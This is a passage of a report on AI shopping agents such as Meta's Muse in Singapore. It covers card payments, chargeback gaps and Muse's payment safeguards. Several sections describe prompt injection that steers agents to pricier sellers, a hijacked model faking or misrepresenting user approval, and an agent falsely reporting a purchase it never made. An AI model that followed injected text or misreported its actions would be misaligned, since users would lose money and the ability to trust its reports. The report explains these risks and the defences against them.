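# AI agents that shop and pay: Meta's Muse in Singapore and who is liable when a purchase goes wrong

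## How a card purchase works when an AI agent makes it

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person across apps and websites. It may sort email, compare prices, fill in a booking form and, with permission, pay. One example is Muse, which Meta (the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp) released in Singapore on 28 October 2026. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which software chooses, orders or pays on someone's behalf. Much of it uses ordinary payment cards, with checks and refund rules that banks and card companies wrote for people who do their own shopping. Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing depends largely on those rules.

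Someone who asks a chatbot for good headphones gets a list and then has to visit a shop's website to buy a pair, while a personal agent can visit the website and place the order. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Muse works in a chat window but runs for longer and more proactively than a typical chatbot. It operates a virtual machine, in effect a separate computer, in Meta's cloud, with a browser that the user can watch.

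Automatic payments have covered electricity bills for decades with nobody present. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group for retail banks, distinguishes them from agent purchases by how much the software decides. An automatic payment follows a fixed rule, such as paying the electricity bill on the 15th, while an agent gets a goal, such as finding and buying the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. Somebody or something has to work out what "best" means.

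*Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026) reports that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, drew a similar distinction in a speech at the Sibos payments conference in Miami. In agent-assisted shopping, the software finds the goods and the person keeps control of the purchase. In agent-delegated shopping, the person authorizes the agent to shop and pay, perhaps within a price limit. One product can work both ways. Muse, for example, requires approval for more sensitive actions but proceeds with lower-risk tasks that the user has already allowed. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step may start approving by reflex. That possibility makes a tap on "approve" weaker evidence of what the user wanted.

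### An ordinary purchase of S$100

Suppose a customer in Singapore orders a S$100 pair of headphones from an online shop and pays by credit card. Three institutions take part besides the customer and the shop. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card. The acquirer is the shop's bank, which collects card payments for it. The card network, such as Mastercard or Visa, routes the payment between the two banks and sets the rules they both follow.

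When the customer presses the Buy button, a payment gateway encrypts the card details and sends them to the seller's bank, according to Lloyds Bank's explanation for shopkeepers, *How online payments work*. The seller's bank then contacts the network. In Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023), the network identifies the issuer, checks the card's security features and sends on the purchase details, and the issuer approves or refuses. The answer goes back along the same chain. The Cloud Security Alliance says the whole exchange should take a few seconds.

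Two checks take place in those few seconds. Authentication checks whether the person paying is the customer. In a physical shop, it relies mostly on the chip and PIN. Online, the issuer may use 3-D Secure, a standard from EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body. Customers usually see it as a request to confirm the payment in the bank's app or enter a one-time code. Authorisation determines whether the payment may go through. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the issuer looks at the account, the card's status and its own risk rules. If a customer proves her identity but has only S$60 of credit left for a more expensive purchase, she passes authentication but fails authorisation.

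The word "authorisation" has two meanings in card payments. In messages between banks, it means the issuer's approval. In a dispute, an authorised payment is one made by the customer or by somebody with the customer's authority. An issuer can therefore approve a payment that the customer never authorised, as happens whenever a thief successfully uses a stolen card.

When the checkout screen shows "Approved", the issuer has sent an approval message and, commonly, placed a hold on S$100 of the customer's credit. The shop has not yet been paid. Clearing usually follows within a day, when the seller's bank sends the record of the purchase through the network and the issuer puts it on the customer's statement. In settlement, the banks pay what they owe each other. The seller's bank then pays the shop, less fees, and the customer repays the issuer when the bill comes.

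If the customer later disputes the payment, only the issuer can start a chargeback to reverse it. Under the procedure in Mastercard's guide, the network credits the issuer with the S$100 and debits the seller's bank. The seller's bank can accept the loss or contest the claim with documents, such as proof of delivery. If it contests the claim, the money moves back to it, and the issuer may then drop the case or continue towards arbitration. Some cases first go through another round, which the seller's bank loses by default if it does not respond within 30 days. In arbitration, Mastercard decides the case, and the losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

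All of this takes place between banks. The seller's bank normally passes a loss on to the seller, and the card issuer deals with the customer. A company that supplies a shopping agent has no part in the procedure unless it is also the seller or one of the banks.

A card number is valuable to a thief because it works almost anywhere. Tokenisation, which also matters for agents, replaces the number with a substitute called a token. EMVCo says the card industry can restrict a token to a single seller, device or type of transaction. If a token is restricted to the headphone shop, a thief who copies it cannot use it at a jeweller. EMVCo (2024) describes the controls that enforce these limits. Mastercard explains that when a shop keeps a card on file, it also obtains a new cryptogram, a one-time cryptographic code, for each transaction.

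Tokenisation makes it far safer to let software pay, because the software never needs to hold the real card number. But it doesn't stop the software from choosing the wrong goods. A token that works only at one headphone shop can still be used to buy the wrong headphones there.

### The same purchase with an agent

Suppose the customer tells a personal agent on Monday night to buy noise-cancelling headphones for no more than S$100, for delivery by Friday, and goes to bed. The agent searches, picks a pair, adds it to the basket and submits the order. The messages from the gateway onwards can be exactly the same as before.

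An AI agent changes an earlier step, the customer's approval. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) points out that when a person clicks the Buy button on a trusted page, the click implicitly supplies both authentication and intent, because it shows that the customer is present and wants this item. The Consumer Bankers Association describes an agent's authority as prospective and conditional. The customer gave that authority on Monday night, for any item that met the description, and took no part at the moment of payment.

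Several of the older checks relied on a person making the purchase. Banks recognise customers partly by their phone, internet address and login, so software that uses all three looks like the customer to the bank. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, said at a conference in June 2026 that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would have detected that the activity wasn't his (American Banker, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

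Anti-fraud systems also sometimes reject payments that the customer did authorise. Banks have tuned their fraud detection to human habits, and Waller said it may need recalibrating for the way agents pay, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). An order that an agent completes in seconds at four in the morning may look like theft. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports a rise in these false declines, which lose sales and annoy buyers but do not produce chargebacks.

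A one-time code has a similar weakness. If the customer is asleep, nobody answers the request and the order fails. If the agent can read the customer's messages, it may be able to enter the code itself, but this shows only that the agent had access to the messages. The customer may also never see the refund terms on the shop's page when an agent does the buying. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, advises sellers to bring those terms to the user's attention before the agent completes the order.

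Waller described the change as a shift from proving that the buyer is an authorised payer to proving that the agent has authority to pay for the buyer. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant and spoke on the same panel as Ward, listed four things for a bank to confirm: that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. Existing technology helps a fair amount with confirming identity and permission, but confirming what the customer meant is much harder.

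The payments industry has so far responded mainly by trying to keep better records of what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses mandates, cryptographically signed statements of what the shopper authorised and what the basket contained. EMVCo took comments until 30 September 2026 on a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared record of the consumer's instructions that the parties to a payment could consult before, during and after it. EMVCo may also develop a marker to show that an agent took part in a transaction. According to Goodwin, Visa already requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records.

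Such records would settle many disputes about whether an agent had a price limit and kept to it, but not about whether it chose well. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready sellers are for agents, notes that signed mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain but do not show that the basket matched the person's request. The mandates also work only where the seller has adopted them.

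### Four ways a purchase can go wrong

An outsider may take over the customer's account by obtaining the password, then order the S$100 headphones to a different address. This is an unauthorised payment, meaning that the account holder gave the payer no authority to make it. PayPal says it typically handles such a claim as an ordinary unauthorised transaction, whether the thief placed the order directly or through an agent.

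An agent that makes a mistaken purchase has real authority to buy. The customer allowed it to buy headphones, and it bought a pair that does not fit her phone. An agent can make such a mistake while following every instruction. Goodwin imagines one that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user did not tell the agent that the ticket had to be usable, because no traveller would think to say so.

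Even if the agent orders correctly, the shop may take the S$100 and send nothing, or send a broken pair.

The remaining danger is prompt injection, in which an AI system mistakes text planted in a web page or message for an instruction. A language model receives both its user's request and the web page as text, and does not always keep the two apart. A product page might contain wording that human visitors do not notice but that steers shopping agents towards one seller. The customer's agent might then pay that seller S$100 for headphones that cost S$40 elsewhere. Nobody has stolen a password, and the customer had permitted the agent to pay.

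Some failures involve no payment. Chana Schoenberger, the editor-in-chief of American Banker, asked the conference panel about an agent that reports having bought a plane ticket when it has bought nothing. The traveller finds out at the airport and misses the trip, and the bank has no transaction to reverse.

### Where the dispute rules fit badly

An issuer needs a ground that the network recognises to make a chargeback, so a customer's unhappiness is not enough. Mastercard's guide sorts the grounds into four groups: fraud, faults in obtaining authorisation, errors at the point of payment (such as charging twice) and cardholder disputes, which include goods that never arrived, were defective or did not match their description. The list does not include a bad choice by an agent. The guide dates from 2023, but the two grounds that matter most here still apply. Redo's *The Mastercard chargeback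 reason codes a Shopify store actually sees* (19 May 2026 edition) still puts a charge the customer does not recognise under code 4837, "no cardholder authorization", and missing goods under 4853, "cardholder dispute".

The rules mostly depend on whether the customer authorised the payment and whether the seller supplied what it sold. In an account takeover, the customer did not authorise the payment. In a non-delivery, the seller did not supply the goods. A mistaken purchase can meet both conditions, because the customer let the agent buy and the shop sent what the order specified, yet she has spent S$100 on headphones she cannot use.

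The customer may be tempted to describe the problem as something else. Goodwin, writing about American credit card law, expects some buyers who simply regret a purchase to claim that the goods were not delivered or accepted. If the issuer credits the customer after investigating, the seller in practice bears the loss even though it filled the order correctly. The customer may also say that she never authorised the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) asks how a seller could prove proper authorisation when an AI agent, rather than the cardholder, started the transaction. The gap is therefore a risk to honest sellers as well as to customers, and who bears the loss may depend on how the customer words the complaint.

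According to The Paypers, Chargebacks911 argues that the whole framework assumes a human makes the purchase decision. The company sells dispute services, so it has an interest in saying this, but Mastercard's list of grounds supports the claim.

Prompt injection is even harder to classify because it resembles both fraud and error. An outsider caused the payment, as in an account takeover, but the bank's records show the customer's own agent paying a real shop with valid permission and a valid token. If the shop planted the injected text, a complaint about misdescribed goods might succeed, or one under Mastercard's fraud heading for "questionable merchant activity". If a third party planted it without the shop's knowledge, the shop made an ordinary sale. The customer could argue that she never authorised a purchase dictated by a stranger, but there is an equally strong argument that she authorised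 the agent that paid. Evidence can also be hard to obtain. The web page may have changed by the time anyone complains, and the agent's supplier, which is not a party to the chargeback, may hold the best surviving record of what the agent read.

Payment companies have begun to fill the gap with their own, differing policies. PayPal still checks whether somebody authorised the payment and whether the item arrived, and does not assess what the AI intended. American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect customers against erroneous purchases by registered AI agents, Fortune (2026) reported. By contrast, under the brokerage Robinhood's terms for agent accounts, the customer assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

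## What Muse can buy and book in Singapore

Muse launched in Singapore on 28 October 2026 as an app for Apple and Android phones and on the web at muse.ai. Singapore was its fourth market, after the United States, Canada and Japan, according to *Meta Muse AI agent goes live in Singapore* (Siew, 2026), an article on the local technology site Techgoondu.

Muse launched in the United States on 8 September, Canada on 18 September, Japan on 23 October and the United Kingdom in November. Reports disagree about the Canadian date. Koh (2026), in The Straits Times' launch report, *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore*, gives 8 September, but Quintet (2026), in *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent*, pointed out at the time that Canada's App Store did not list Muse that day. This report uses 18 September because Meta announced the Canadian release in a post on X that day, according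 to Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*.

By 22 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The research firm Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million downloads, rather than accounts, in the US alone, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Fewer people use Muse regularly. A few weeks after the American launch, Meta's internal data showed just over 3 million people prompting Muse at least once a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily, according to Сизов's Ukrainian report on Meta's October earnings call, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів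 користувачів* (2026).

On the same call, Zuckerberg named shopping as the most common use. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agents are now available to users in Singapore*, reports that more than 25% of users had asked for help finding better deals and making purchases, and that the average purchase was more than US$200. Some of those users may not have bought anything, so the 25% does not show how many people have let Muse spend their money. The average purchase is over twice the price of the S$100 headphones in the earlier example. Both figures predate the Singapore launch.

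In Singapore, Muse is free up to a weekly usage limit, which Meta considers enough for most of what people need. Subscription plans for more complex work cost between S$22 and S$139 and include more tokens or credits, the units Meta uses to limit usage, reported Koh, who did not give the billing period. Meta also intends to take a percentage of commerce through Muse, Сизов reported. That would give the company a financial interest in whether users buy, and possibly in where they buy.

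### The eight partners

A connector links Muse to another service with the user's authorisation. People in Singapore can connect Gmail, Google Calendar and Instagram, according to DANAMIC's *Try Meta's Muse AI Agent Free at New Bahru* (2026). These three mostly give Muse information about the user's plans and tastes. For shopping and travel, Meta announced eight local partners: the online marketplaces Shopee and Lazada, the ride-hailing and payment app Grab, the cashback service ShopBack, Singapore Airlines, and the travel apps Agoda, Klook and Trip.com.

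Koh wrote that users would be able to connect the eight companies gradually, and CNA's *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026) reported that some connector features would also arrive after the launch. Muse may therefore not yet be able to buy from every company on the list.

The evidence is clearest for ShopBack and Agoda. ShopBack announced on launch day that its connector was available to members in Singapore, according to FinWave Japan's report *ShopBackがMetaのAI「Muse」と接続、シンガポールでキャッシュバック付き買い物支援* (2026). Agoda followed on 30 October with a connector for Singapore and Japan, and described itself as the first digital travel platform in the region to have one. If Agoda's claim is right, Klook and Trip.com did not yet have working connectors two days after the launch. The claim is weaker evidence about Singapore Airlines, since Agoda may not count an airline as a digital travel platform.

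On 19 November, DANAMIC, a Singapore lifestyle site, advised readers to treat the partnerships as Meta's plan rather than a fixed timetable. On 22 November, its article *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Free to Test at New Bahru* (2026) still listed all eight companies as partners.

| Partner | What the connection is for | Can Muse complete a purchase? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShopBack | Comparing prices after cashback; finding restaurant deals | Yes, at the linked shop, once the user approves | 28 October |
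| Agoda | Finding destinations, booking hotels, managing itineraries | Yes, for hotels | Live by 30 October |
| Shopee | Comparing prices and ordering goods | Not specified at launch | No date given at launch |
| Lazada | Comparing prices and ordering goods | Not specified at launch | No date given at launch |
| Grab | Not spelled out; Grab offers rides, payments and deliveries | Not specified at launch | No date given at launch |
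| Singapore Airlines | Finding and comparing fares | Not specified at launch | No date given at launch |
| Klook | Booking travel activities | Not specified at launch | No date given at launch |
| Trip.com | Comparing and booking travel | Not specified at launch | No date given at launch |

The uses in the last six rows are partly inferred, because Koh described what the connections would do as a group. Koh said they would find the most competitive prices for goods and flights, order the groceries for a particular meal, and book travel experiences to suit the user's plans. Two of those three uses involve buying, so Meta evidently intends at least some of the remaining connectors to do more than search.

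The user also decides how much access Muse has to a connected account. With read-only access, Muse can see the account's data but cannot send messages, change files or make purchases. A shopper could give Muse read-only access to a marketplace, let it compare prices there, and place every order herself.

### Buying without a connector

Muse can use its browser to act on websites that have no connector. It can open pages, fill in forms and negotiate for the user, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Koh reported that in Singapore it can research a purchase, look for available restaurant tables, reserve one and search for online deals without any direct link to the businesses. The user can stop it and take over the browser at any time.

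If a site requires an account, the user can type in a password or store one, and Muse can log in without seeing it. In principle, Muse can therefore order from any shop, even one that isn't a partner, unless the shop blocks outside agents, as Amazon and some other sellers do.

A connector should be more dependable than the browser, because the information comes from the partner's own systems and Muse does not have to navigate pages built for people. It can also make the source of a mistake harder to identify. Agoda's connector links Muse to Agoda's own AI travel assistant, so two companies' AI systems handle the request before anyone makes a booking. If the hotel is in the wrong town, either system may have caused the mistake.

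### Shopping

At its simplest, Muse compares prices, for example for a pair of shoes sold by several online shops. It keeps working on a task after the user closes the app and returns when something changes or it needs permission. Meta's seasonal suggestions for Singapore include watching the price of a gift until 12.12, the online sales day on 12 December. Muse asks for approval before it buys, so if the price drops while the user is asleep, the order has to wait until she wakes up.

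ShopBack's connector covers the details of a purchase more fully than the others do. ShopBack pays its members cashback, a portion of the price, when they buy through its links. A member can ask Muse whether to buy something now or wait, and Muse checks which shops sell the item and which of them offers the most cashback. It can alert the member shortly before a shop's cashback rate goes up. It also warns about anything that would forfeit the cashback, such as using a promotional code the shop doesn't allow with it. If the member approves, Muse can complete the purchase through the ShopBack link, or the member can follow the link and buy the item directly.

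A price "after cashback" is lower than the amount the customer first pays. Suppose one shop sells the headphones for S$100 with 8% cashback and another sells them for S$95 with none. Muse would rank the first shop as cheaper, at S$92. The customer would still pay S$100 at checkout, and the S$8 would reach her ShopBack account only after the cashback was confirmed. Someone who told Muse to spend no more than S$95 might be surprised by the S$100 charge, even though the comparison was accurate.

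The purchase is between the member and the shop, according to FinWave Japan. ShopBack supplies the link and the cashback but does not sell the headphones.

### Flights, hotels and tickets

Muse users can search for and book hotels through Agoda. Agoda also lists more than 130,000 flight routes and 300,000 activities, but in its announcement it mentions booking only hotels through the connector.

It is less clear how much of a flight booking Muse can handle. Siew wrote that Muse is supposed to help users buy airline tickets and may prompt them to confirm a booking when fares drop. Through ShopBack, a member can ask, for example, for flights to Tokyo in December with cashback included. Muse compares offers from ShopBack's travel partners, including multi-city routes, and provides a booking link. It can also compare fares in its own browser. The Singapore Airlines connector might eventually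 let Muse book directly with the airline, but the launch reports did not say when, or whether it would cover payment as well as search.

Koh's report mentions travel experiences, the kind of tours and attraction tickets that Klook sells, but not concert or cinema tickets. Muse might still be able to buy a concert ticket through its browser if the seller's site allowed it.

Meta has also promoted Muse for planning trips without making a purchase. Muse can turn a user's saved Instagram travel posts into an itinerary for the year-end holidays, or compare flights and hotels for a long weekend. DANAMIC thought the itinerary feature was the most likely to change how people plan, because many trips begin as a folder of saved posts that people never reopen.

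### Restaurants

Muse can find an available table and reserve it through its browser, without a connector to the restaurant. Meta's examples include a team's Christmas lunch and a Chinese New Year reunion dinner, for which tables are hard to get. ShopBack members can also ask for restaurants where they have a deal. Muse shows the deals they already hold, can claim new ones, and explains how to pay with ShopBack Pay. The diner then makes the payment at the counter.

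Meta promises that Muse will always ask before making a purchase or sending an email. This promise may not cover free reservations, which are neither, but a reservation can cost the user money if the restaurant charges for no-shows.

### How it did in Singapore tests

When The Straits Times tried Muse for its launch article, Muse easily booked a restaurant but failed to cancel the reservation. It tried to log in to a nonexistent account on Chope, a restaurant-booking platform. The article does not explain why Muse tried to use such an account. A diner in this situation still has a table in her name and must find another way to cancel, so it would help to keep the restaurant's phone number and the confirmation when booking through Muse.

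Muse also suggested a restaurant that had recently closed. Google's listing for it was out of date, so a person relying on that listing could have made the same mistake. Muse evidently did not check the listing against anything more recent.

Muse did better with tasks that nobody had asked it to do. It monitored online weather forecasts and sent reminders to bring an umbrella. It also found an overseas trip in the reporter's iPhone calendar and pointed out the visa requirements for business travel and the digital arrival card the traveller would need to complete. A mistaken reminder is easier to ignore than a mistaken booking.

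Koh's account is fair evidence that Muse can handle a simple reservation and may struggle to undo one. It doesn't include a completed purchase, so it doesn't show how well Muse chooses or pays for goods in Singapore. Meta warns people when they register that Muse may make mistakes and that they should review its work.

Other local coverage has offered more caution than hands-on testing. Siew noted that Muse had been known to get stuck elsewhere when information was incomplete, and had sometimes misrepresented its user. He argued that handing over emails, an airline account and shopping details takes far more trust than asking a chatbot to write an essay. Meta let people try the agent at a free event on 21 and 22 November at New Bahru, a shopping and dining complex. DANAMIC encouraged visitors to bring a real task, such as booking a reunion dinner.

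## How Muse pays: approval, one-time card and purchase protection

Most of what is known about how Muse pays comes from the companies that built the payment system and people who have examined it. Suppose the customer from the earlier example asks Muse for noise-cancelling headphones costing no more than S$100.

### The computer Muse works on

Her message goes from the app to a virtual machine in Meta's cloud that no other user's agent can reach. Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the machine has two parts. One part, the runtime cell, contains Muse, its files and the tools it runs. The other holds the user's more sensitive data and the programs that check on Muse. Software that gains full administrator rights inside the cell has no special rights over the rest of the machine, so an attacker who took control of Muse should not also control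 the checks.

Meta separated the two because Muse has to read whatever shops put on their pages, and a product description might contain a prompt injection. Sheasha writes that the design assumes the agent may be under attack. That assumption is sensible, because Meta admitted in its safety report on the original Muse Spark, the first of the models behind Muse, that the model was susceptible to prompt injection when it acted as an agent, as many rival models are. Meta has since trained the model to be aware of such attacks, and separate AI models inspect its inputs and outputs.

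In October 2025, Meta published a rule for this problem, the Agents Rule of Two. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. A purchase needs all three, because Muse reads the shop's page, uses the customer's card and places an order. The rule therefore requires supervision by a person or some other reliable check, and Muse's design uses both.

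The machine is private from other users but not yet from Meta. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that an engineering vice-president at Meta told Wired the company's policies forbid it from looking inside, though it technically could. Meta planned to introduce a version later in 2026 that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds.

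### A card that Muse can use but not read

A credential store outside the runtime cell holds the user's saved card details and passwords, which Muse can use at checkout but not read. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that the system uses surrogate tokens in place of the real details. In effect, Muse asks to pay with "card A", and a program outside the cell supplies the number.

A web page can't trick Muse into sending the card number to a stranger, because Muse doesn't have the number. But the store protects the money less well, since a hijacked Muse could still try to use the card to order ten pairs of headphones.

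### Allow, block or ask

Sentinel, a separate program that Muse cannot override, is meant to stop that order. It checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and lets a request through if an existing policy permits it. Otherwise, it notifies the user and asks for approval, according to SiliconANGLE. Sentinel can also block a request, and the order stops if the customer refuses it.

Users can set some of these permissions in advance. Axios reports that a permission can apply to one task, service or transaction, or last for a set period. Narrow permissions mean more interruptions, while broad ones let Muse do more that the user never sees. Stripe says the user has to approve the total of every purchase made through Link, its digital wallet.

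The approval request has to reach the customer without passing through the language model. Otherwise, a hijacked model could ask "Shall I save this pair for later?" and treat a yes as permission to pay, or report a yes that the customer never gave. Meta's designers therefore put the request on an approval card with fixed accept and reject buttons instead of leaving this step to conversation, according to PPC Land, a news site about online marketing. Sentinel runs outside the cell, and the app connects directly to the virtual machine, so the customer's tap can reach Sentinel without passing through the model.

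The wording on the approval card may be less reliable than the buttons. Sentinel can check where a request is going, but the description of the goods may still come from Muse or the shop's page. A customer who accepts "headphones, S$99" has clearly approved a payment of S$99, but Sentinel cannot check whether the headphones will work with her phone.

Most of the public information about Sentinel comes from Meta. The company released Muse over staff objections about its security, according to TechCentral's agency report *Meta's new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026). Meta has since offered outsiders up to $300,000 for a valid report of a weakness, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Sheasha expects the safety systems to make Muse's mistakes rarer and less damaging.

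### Why Muse does not ask more often

By the time the approval card appears, Muse has already chosen, without asking, which shops to search, which pair to buy and perhaps which colour. Meta has Muse ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, to avoid the reflexive approval its executives described to Axios. *How We Designed Muse*, a Meta design post by Mona Sarantakos with Christine Awad, calls this banner blindness, according to PPC Land.

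People can stop reading prompts when they see too many, as they do with cookie notices. If Muse asked twenty questions before buying one pair of headphones, users might give the least attention to the last one, which approves the payment. They would be more likely to read a single question at the end carefully.

The disadvantage is that any earlier mistakes are already in the order when the customer first sees it. Muse may have chosen a plug that does not fit her phone, or missed a cheaper shop because a page failed to load. Muse did not ask her about these steps because each was easy to undo at the time. If the card shows S$99 and the limit was S$100, nothing looks wrong. To catch the mistake, she would have to open the order and check the details, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

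Meta also has to decide in advance which actions are hard to undo. Even booking a table can be one of them, because Muse failed to cancel a booking in the Straits Times' test.

Meta plans to take a cut of purchases, so it also has a financial interest in interrupting shoppers as little as possible. Each question gives a shopper a chance to change her mind, and Meta would earn no fee on a purchase she abandons. This does not prove that revenue influenced the design, and the argument about fatigue is a good one anyway. Figures on how often users reject purchases that Muse proposes would help show whether they read the card.

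### Three routes through the checkout

Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the Muse app's code, found three ways for Muse to complete an order, PPC Land reports. He posted his analysis on LinkedIn about three hours after Meta announced Muse. The analysis is good evidence of what Meta built into the app in September, but it does not show that all three ways work for every user, or in Singapore.

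In browser mode, Muse opens the shop's ordinary checkout page and types card details into the form. The seller receives the same details a human customer would send, such as a name, delivery address and card number, so the order may not reveal that an agent placed it. The seller may still become suspicious, partly because the browser runs in Meta's cloud rather than on the customer's phone. Brent Peterson, who writes about agentic commerce, commented under the post that an agent filling in a card form looks like the spam bots sellers have fought for years. Kaziukėnas expects most website operators to block agents that work this way.

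The second route goes through Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops. Muse exchanges order data with Shopify's systems instead of filling in a web page. Kaziukėnas thought this was "most likely" Shop Pay, Shopify's own payment service, running over the Universal Commerce Protocol. Google introduced that protocol in January 2026 as a standard for purchases by AI agents. Meta did not mention the protocol in its launch post and described Shop Pay as coming soon, so he may have found code for a feature that Meta had not yet switched on.

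If he is right about the protocol, the seller can probably tell that an agent is buying. Manil Uppal, who works on shopping tools for agents, wrote in the same discussion that both Shopify and the individual shop must approve this kind of access. In May 2026, a few months before Muse appeared, the firm Originality.ai scanned more than three million websites and found only 26 with the files that the protocol uses.

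Stripe Link mode is for shops that already use Stripe to take payments. In this mode, too, Muse exchanges data through a purpose-built interface. The seller presumably sees a payment through Link, which human customers also use. It is unclear whether the seller can tell from the payment that software placed the order.

Kaziukėnas found that Muse uses a more structured route when the shop's systems support one. This should prevent some mistakes, because an order sent as data can name the exact model and colour, whereas a web form may have a pre-ticked box for an extended warranty. A structured route cannot correct a bad choice that Muse made before checkout.

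Muse asks the user to allow or deny each route before it goes ahead. A user who denies all three can still pay on the shop's own website directly.

### How the single-use card works

Stripe introduced Link's wallet for agents earlier in 2026, and other AI agents, including Grok Bot, also use it. According to Stripe, Muse pays with the payment method saved in the customer's Link account at the more than one million businesses that accept Link. Link issues a single-use virtual card only for purchases at other businesses. Meta's launch post and some news reports are less precise and give the impression that every purchase through Link gets a new card number.

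Suppose an American customer sends Muse to a headphone shop that does not accept Link, and the total comes to US$79. She approves the total in the chat. Link issues a card number for the purchase, Muse enters it in the shop's form, and the shop's bank handles it much like any other card. Neither Muse nor the shop sees the details of the card or account she actually pays with.

Stripe describes the card as "scoped to the approved purchase" but does not spell out the limits in its announcement. At a minimum, the number should not work twice or for more than the approved total. Link may also restrict it to one seller, as card companies can do with a token. A shop should also be unable to charge the card again if it tries to turn a free trial into a monthly subscription.

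These limits may sometimes block a legitimate charge. For example, the card might decline a deposit that a hotel wants to hold on top of the room price.

Once the payment goes through, the purchase should appear in Muse's activity log. The user opens the log by tapping Muse's avatar, and can also see there which permissions she has approved. The log could later help her show what she asked for and what Muse did. The shop's confirmation is also worth keeping because it is better evidence that the order exists.

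### Paying from Singapore

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether people in Singapore can use Link with Muse. Stripe's announcement refers only to US consumers, and Meta's description of Link dates from the US launch. Stripe may have extended the service since then, but Singapore users should not assume they have the single-use card or the purchase protection until the app offers to connect a Link account.

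Without Link, Muse would most likely pay in browser mode with the customer's own card. Meta says Muse can use stored payment methods without seeing them, so it could probably complete a shop's payment form with a card from the credential store. The shop would then receive the customer's real card number. Her bank might ask her to confirm the payment in its app, which would give her another chance to notice a mistake.

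It is not clear which payment method Muse uses for purchases through ShopBack and Agoda. Shop Pay may eventually provide another option.

The customer's most cautious choice is to let Muse find the headphones and then pay for them herself on the shop's website. This takes a minute or two longer, but she sees the order page, including the delivery address and the refund terms. It also works whatever payment methods Meta supports in Singapore.

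### What Link's purchase protection covers

Meta announced Muse as the first AI agent to come with Link's purchase protections, which are free on "eligible purchases". These mostly cover problems that can affect any purchase, whether a person or an agent places the order, though a shopper might reasonably expect them to cover Muse's mistakes too.

PPC Land found four kinds of protection on Link's help page, each with a maximum amount per claim. The examples in the table are based only on the names of the protections, and the full terms may cover less.

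| Protection | Maximum per claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | £500 | Someone steals the new headphones |
| No-fee returns | £250 | The shop charges for sending them back |
| Price protection | £500 | The price falls soon after the purchase |
| Refund guarantee | £1,000 | The customer cannot get a refund from the shop |

The insurance firm Cover Genius provides the protection through its XCover service. It uses the information the buyer submits to decide whether a claim qualifies. A customer with broken headphones would therefore make an insurance claim, separate from any dispute with her card issuer.

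It is unclear where these amounts apply. They are in pounds, but when PPC Land checked the page, Muse was available only in the United States and, according to a banner on the page, the feature was not available in the reader's region. The figures may describe a British version of the cover. Muse has since launched in the United Kingdom, but that does not confirm that British users get these amounts. Nothing in PPC Land's description of the page confirms any cover for Singapore.

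Meta calls the last protection a return guarantee, while Link's page calls it a refund guarantee. The difference could matter if an agent buys the wrong thing. A return guarantee would normally pay if the shop refused to take back an unwanted item, while a refund guarantee might pay only if the shop already owed a refund and failed to provide it.

None of the four protections is meant to cover a bad choice by an agent. If Muse buys headphones that don't fit the customer's phone, the no-fee returns may cover the cost of sending them back if the shop accepts returns. If it doesn't, she may have to keep them, unless the guarantee covers unwanted goods. Price protection may help if the shop cuts its price the following week, but it probably won't repay an extra S$20 she spent because Muse overlooked a cheaper shop on the day of purchase.

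The four categories seem designed for physical goods, so they probably exclude a flight on the wrong date or a hotel in the wrong town. They also do not appear to cover costs resulting from a mistake, such as a second ticket bought at the airport. If Muse reports a purchase that it never made, there is no purchase to insure. If a thief takes over the account and makes purchases, the customer needs to report an unauthorised payment to her card issuer.

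Link's purchase protection also applies only if the customer pays through Link. A customer in Singapore who lets Muse use her own card in browser mode would have to rely on the shop's returns policy, her card issuer's dispute process and Singapore law.

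## Purchases and bookings that Muse got wrong

The three best-documented cases of Muse causing trouble with a purchase or sale date from September and October 2026, before the Singapore launch. They involve a hotel room in California, a second-hand keyboard in Toronto and ten luxury items that nobody bought. In each case the user had given Muse access to the account it used, and no hacker was involved. In the last case, Muse did what the user asked.

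### Two hotel rooms for one stay

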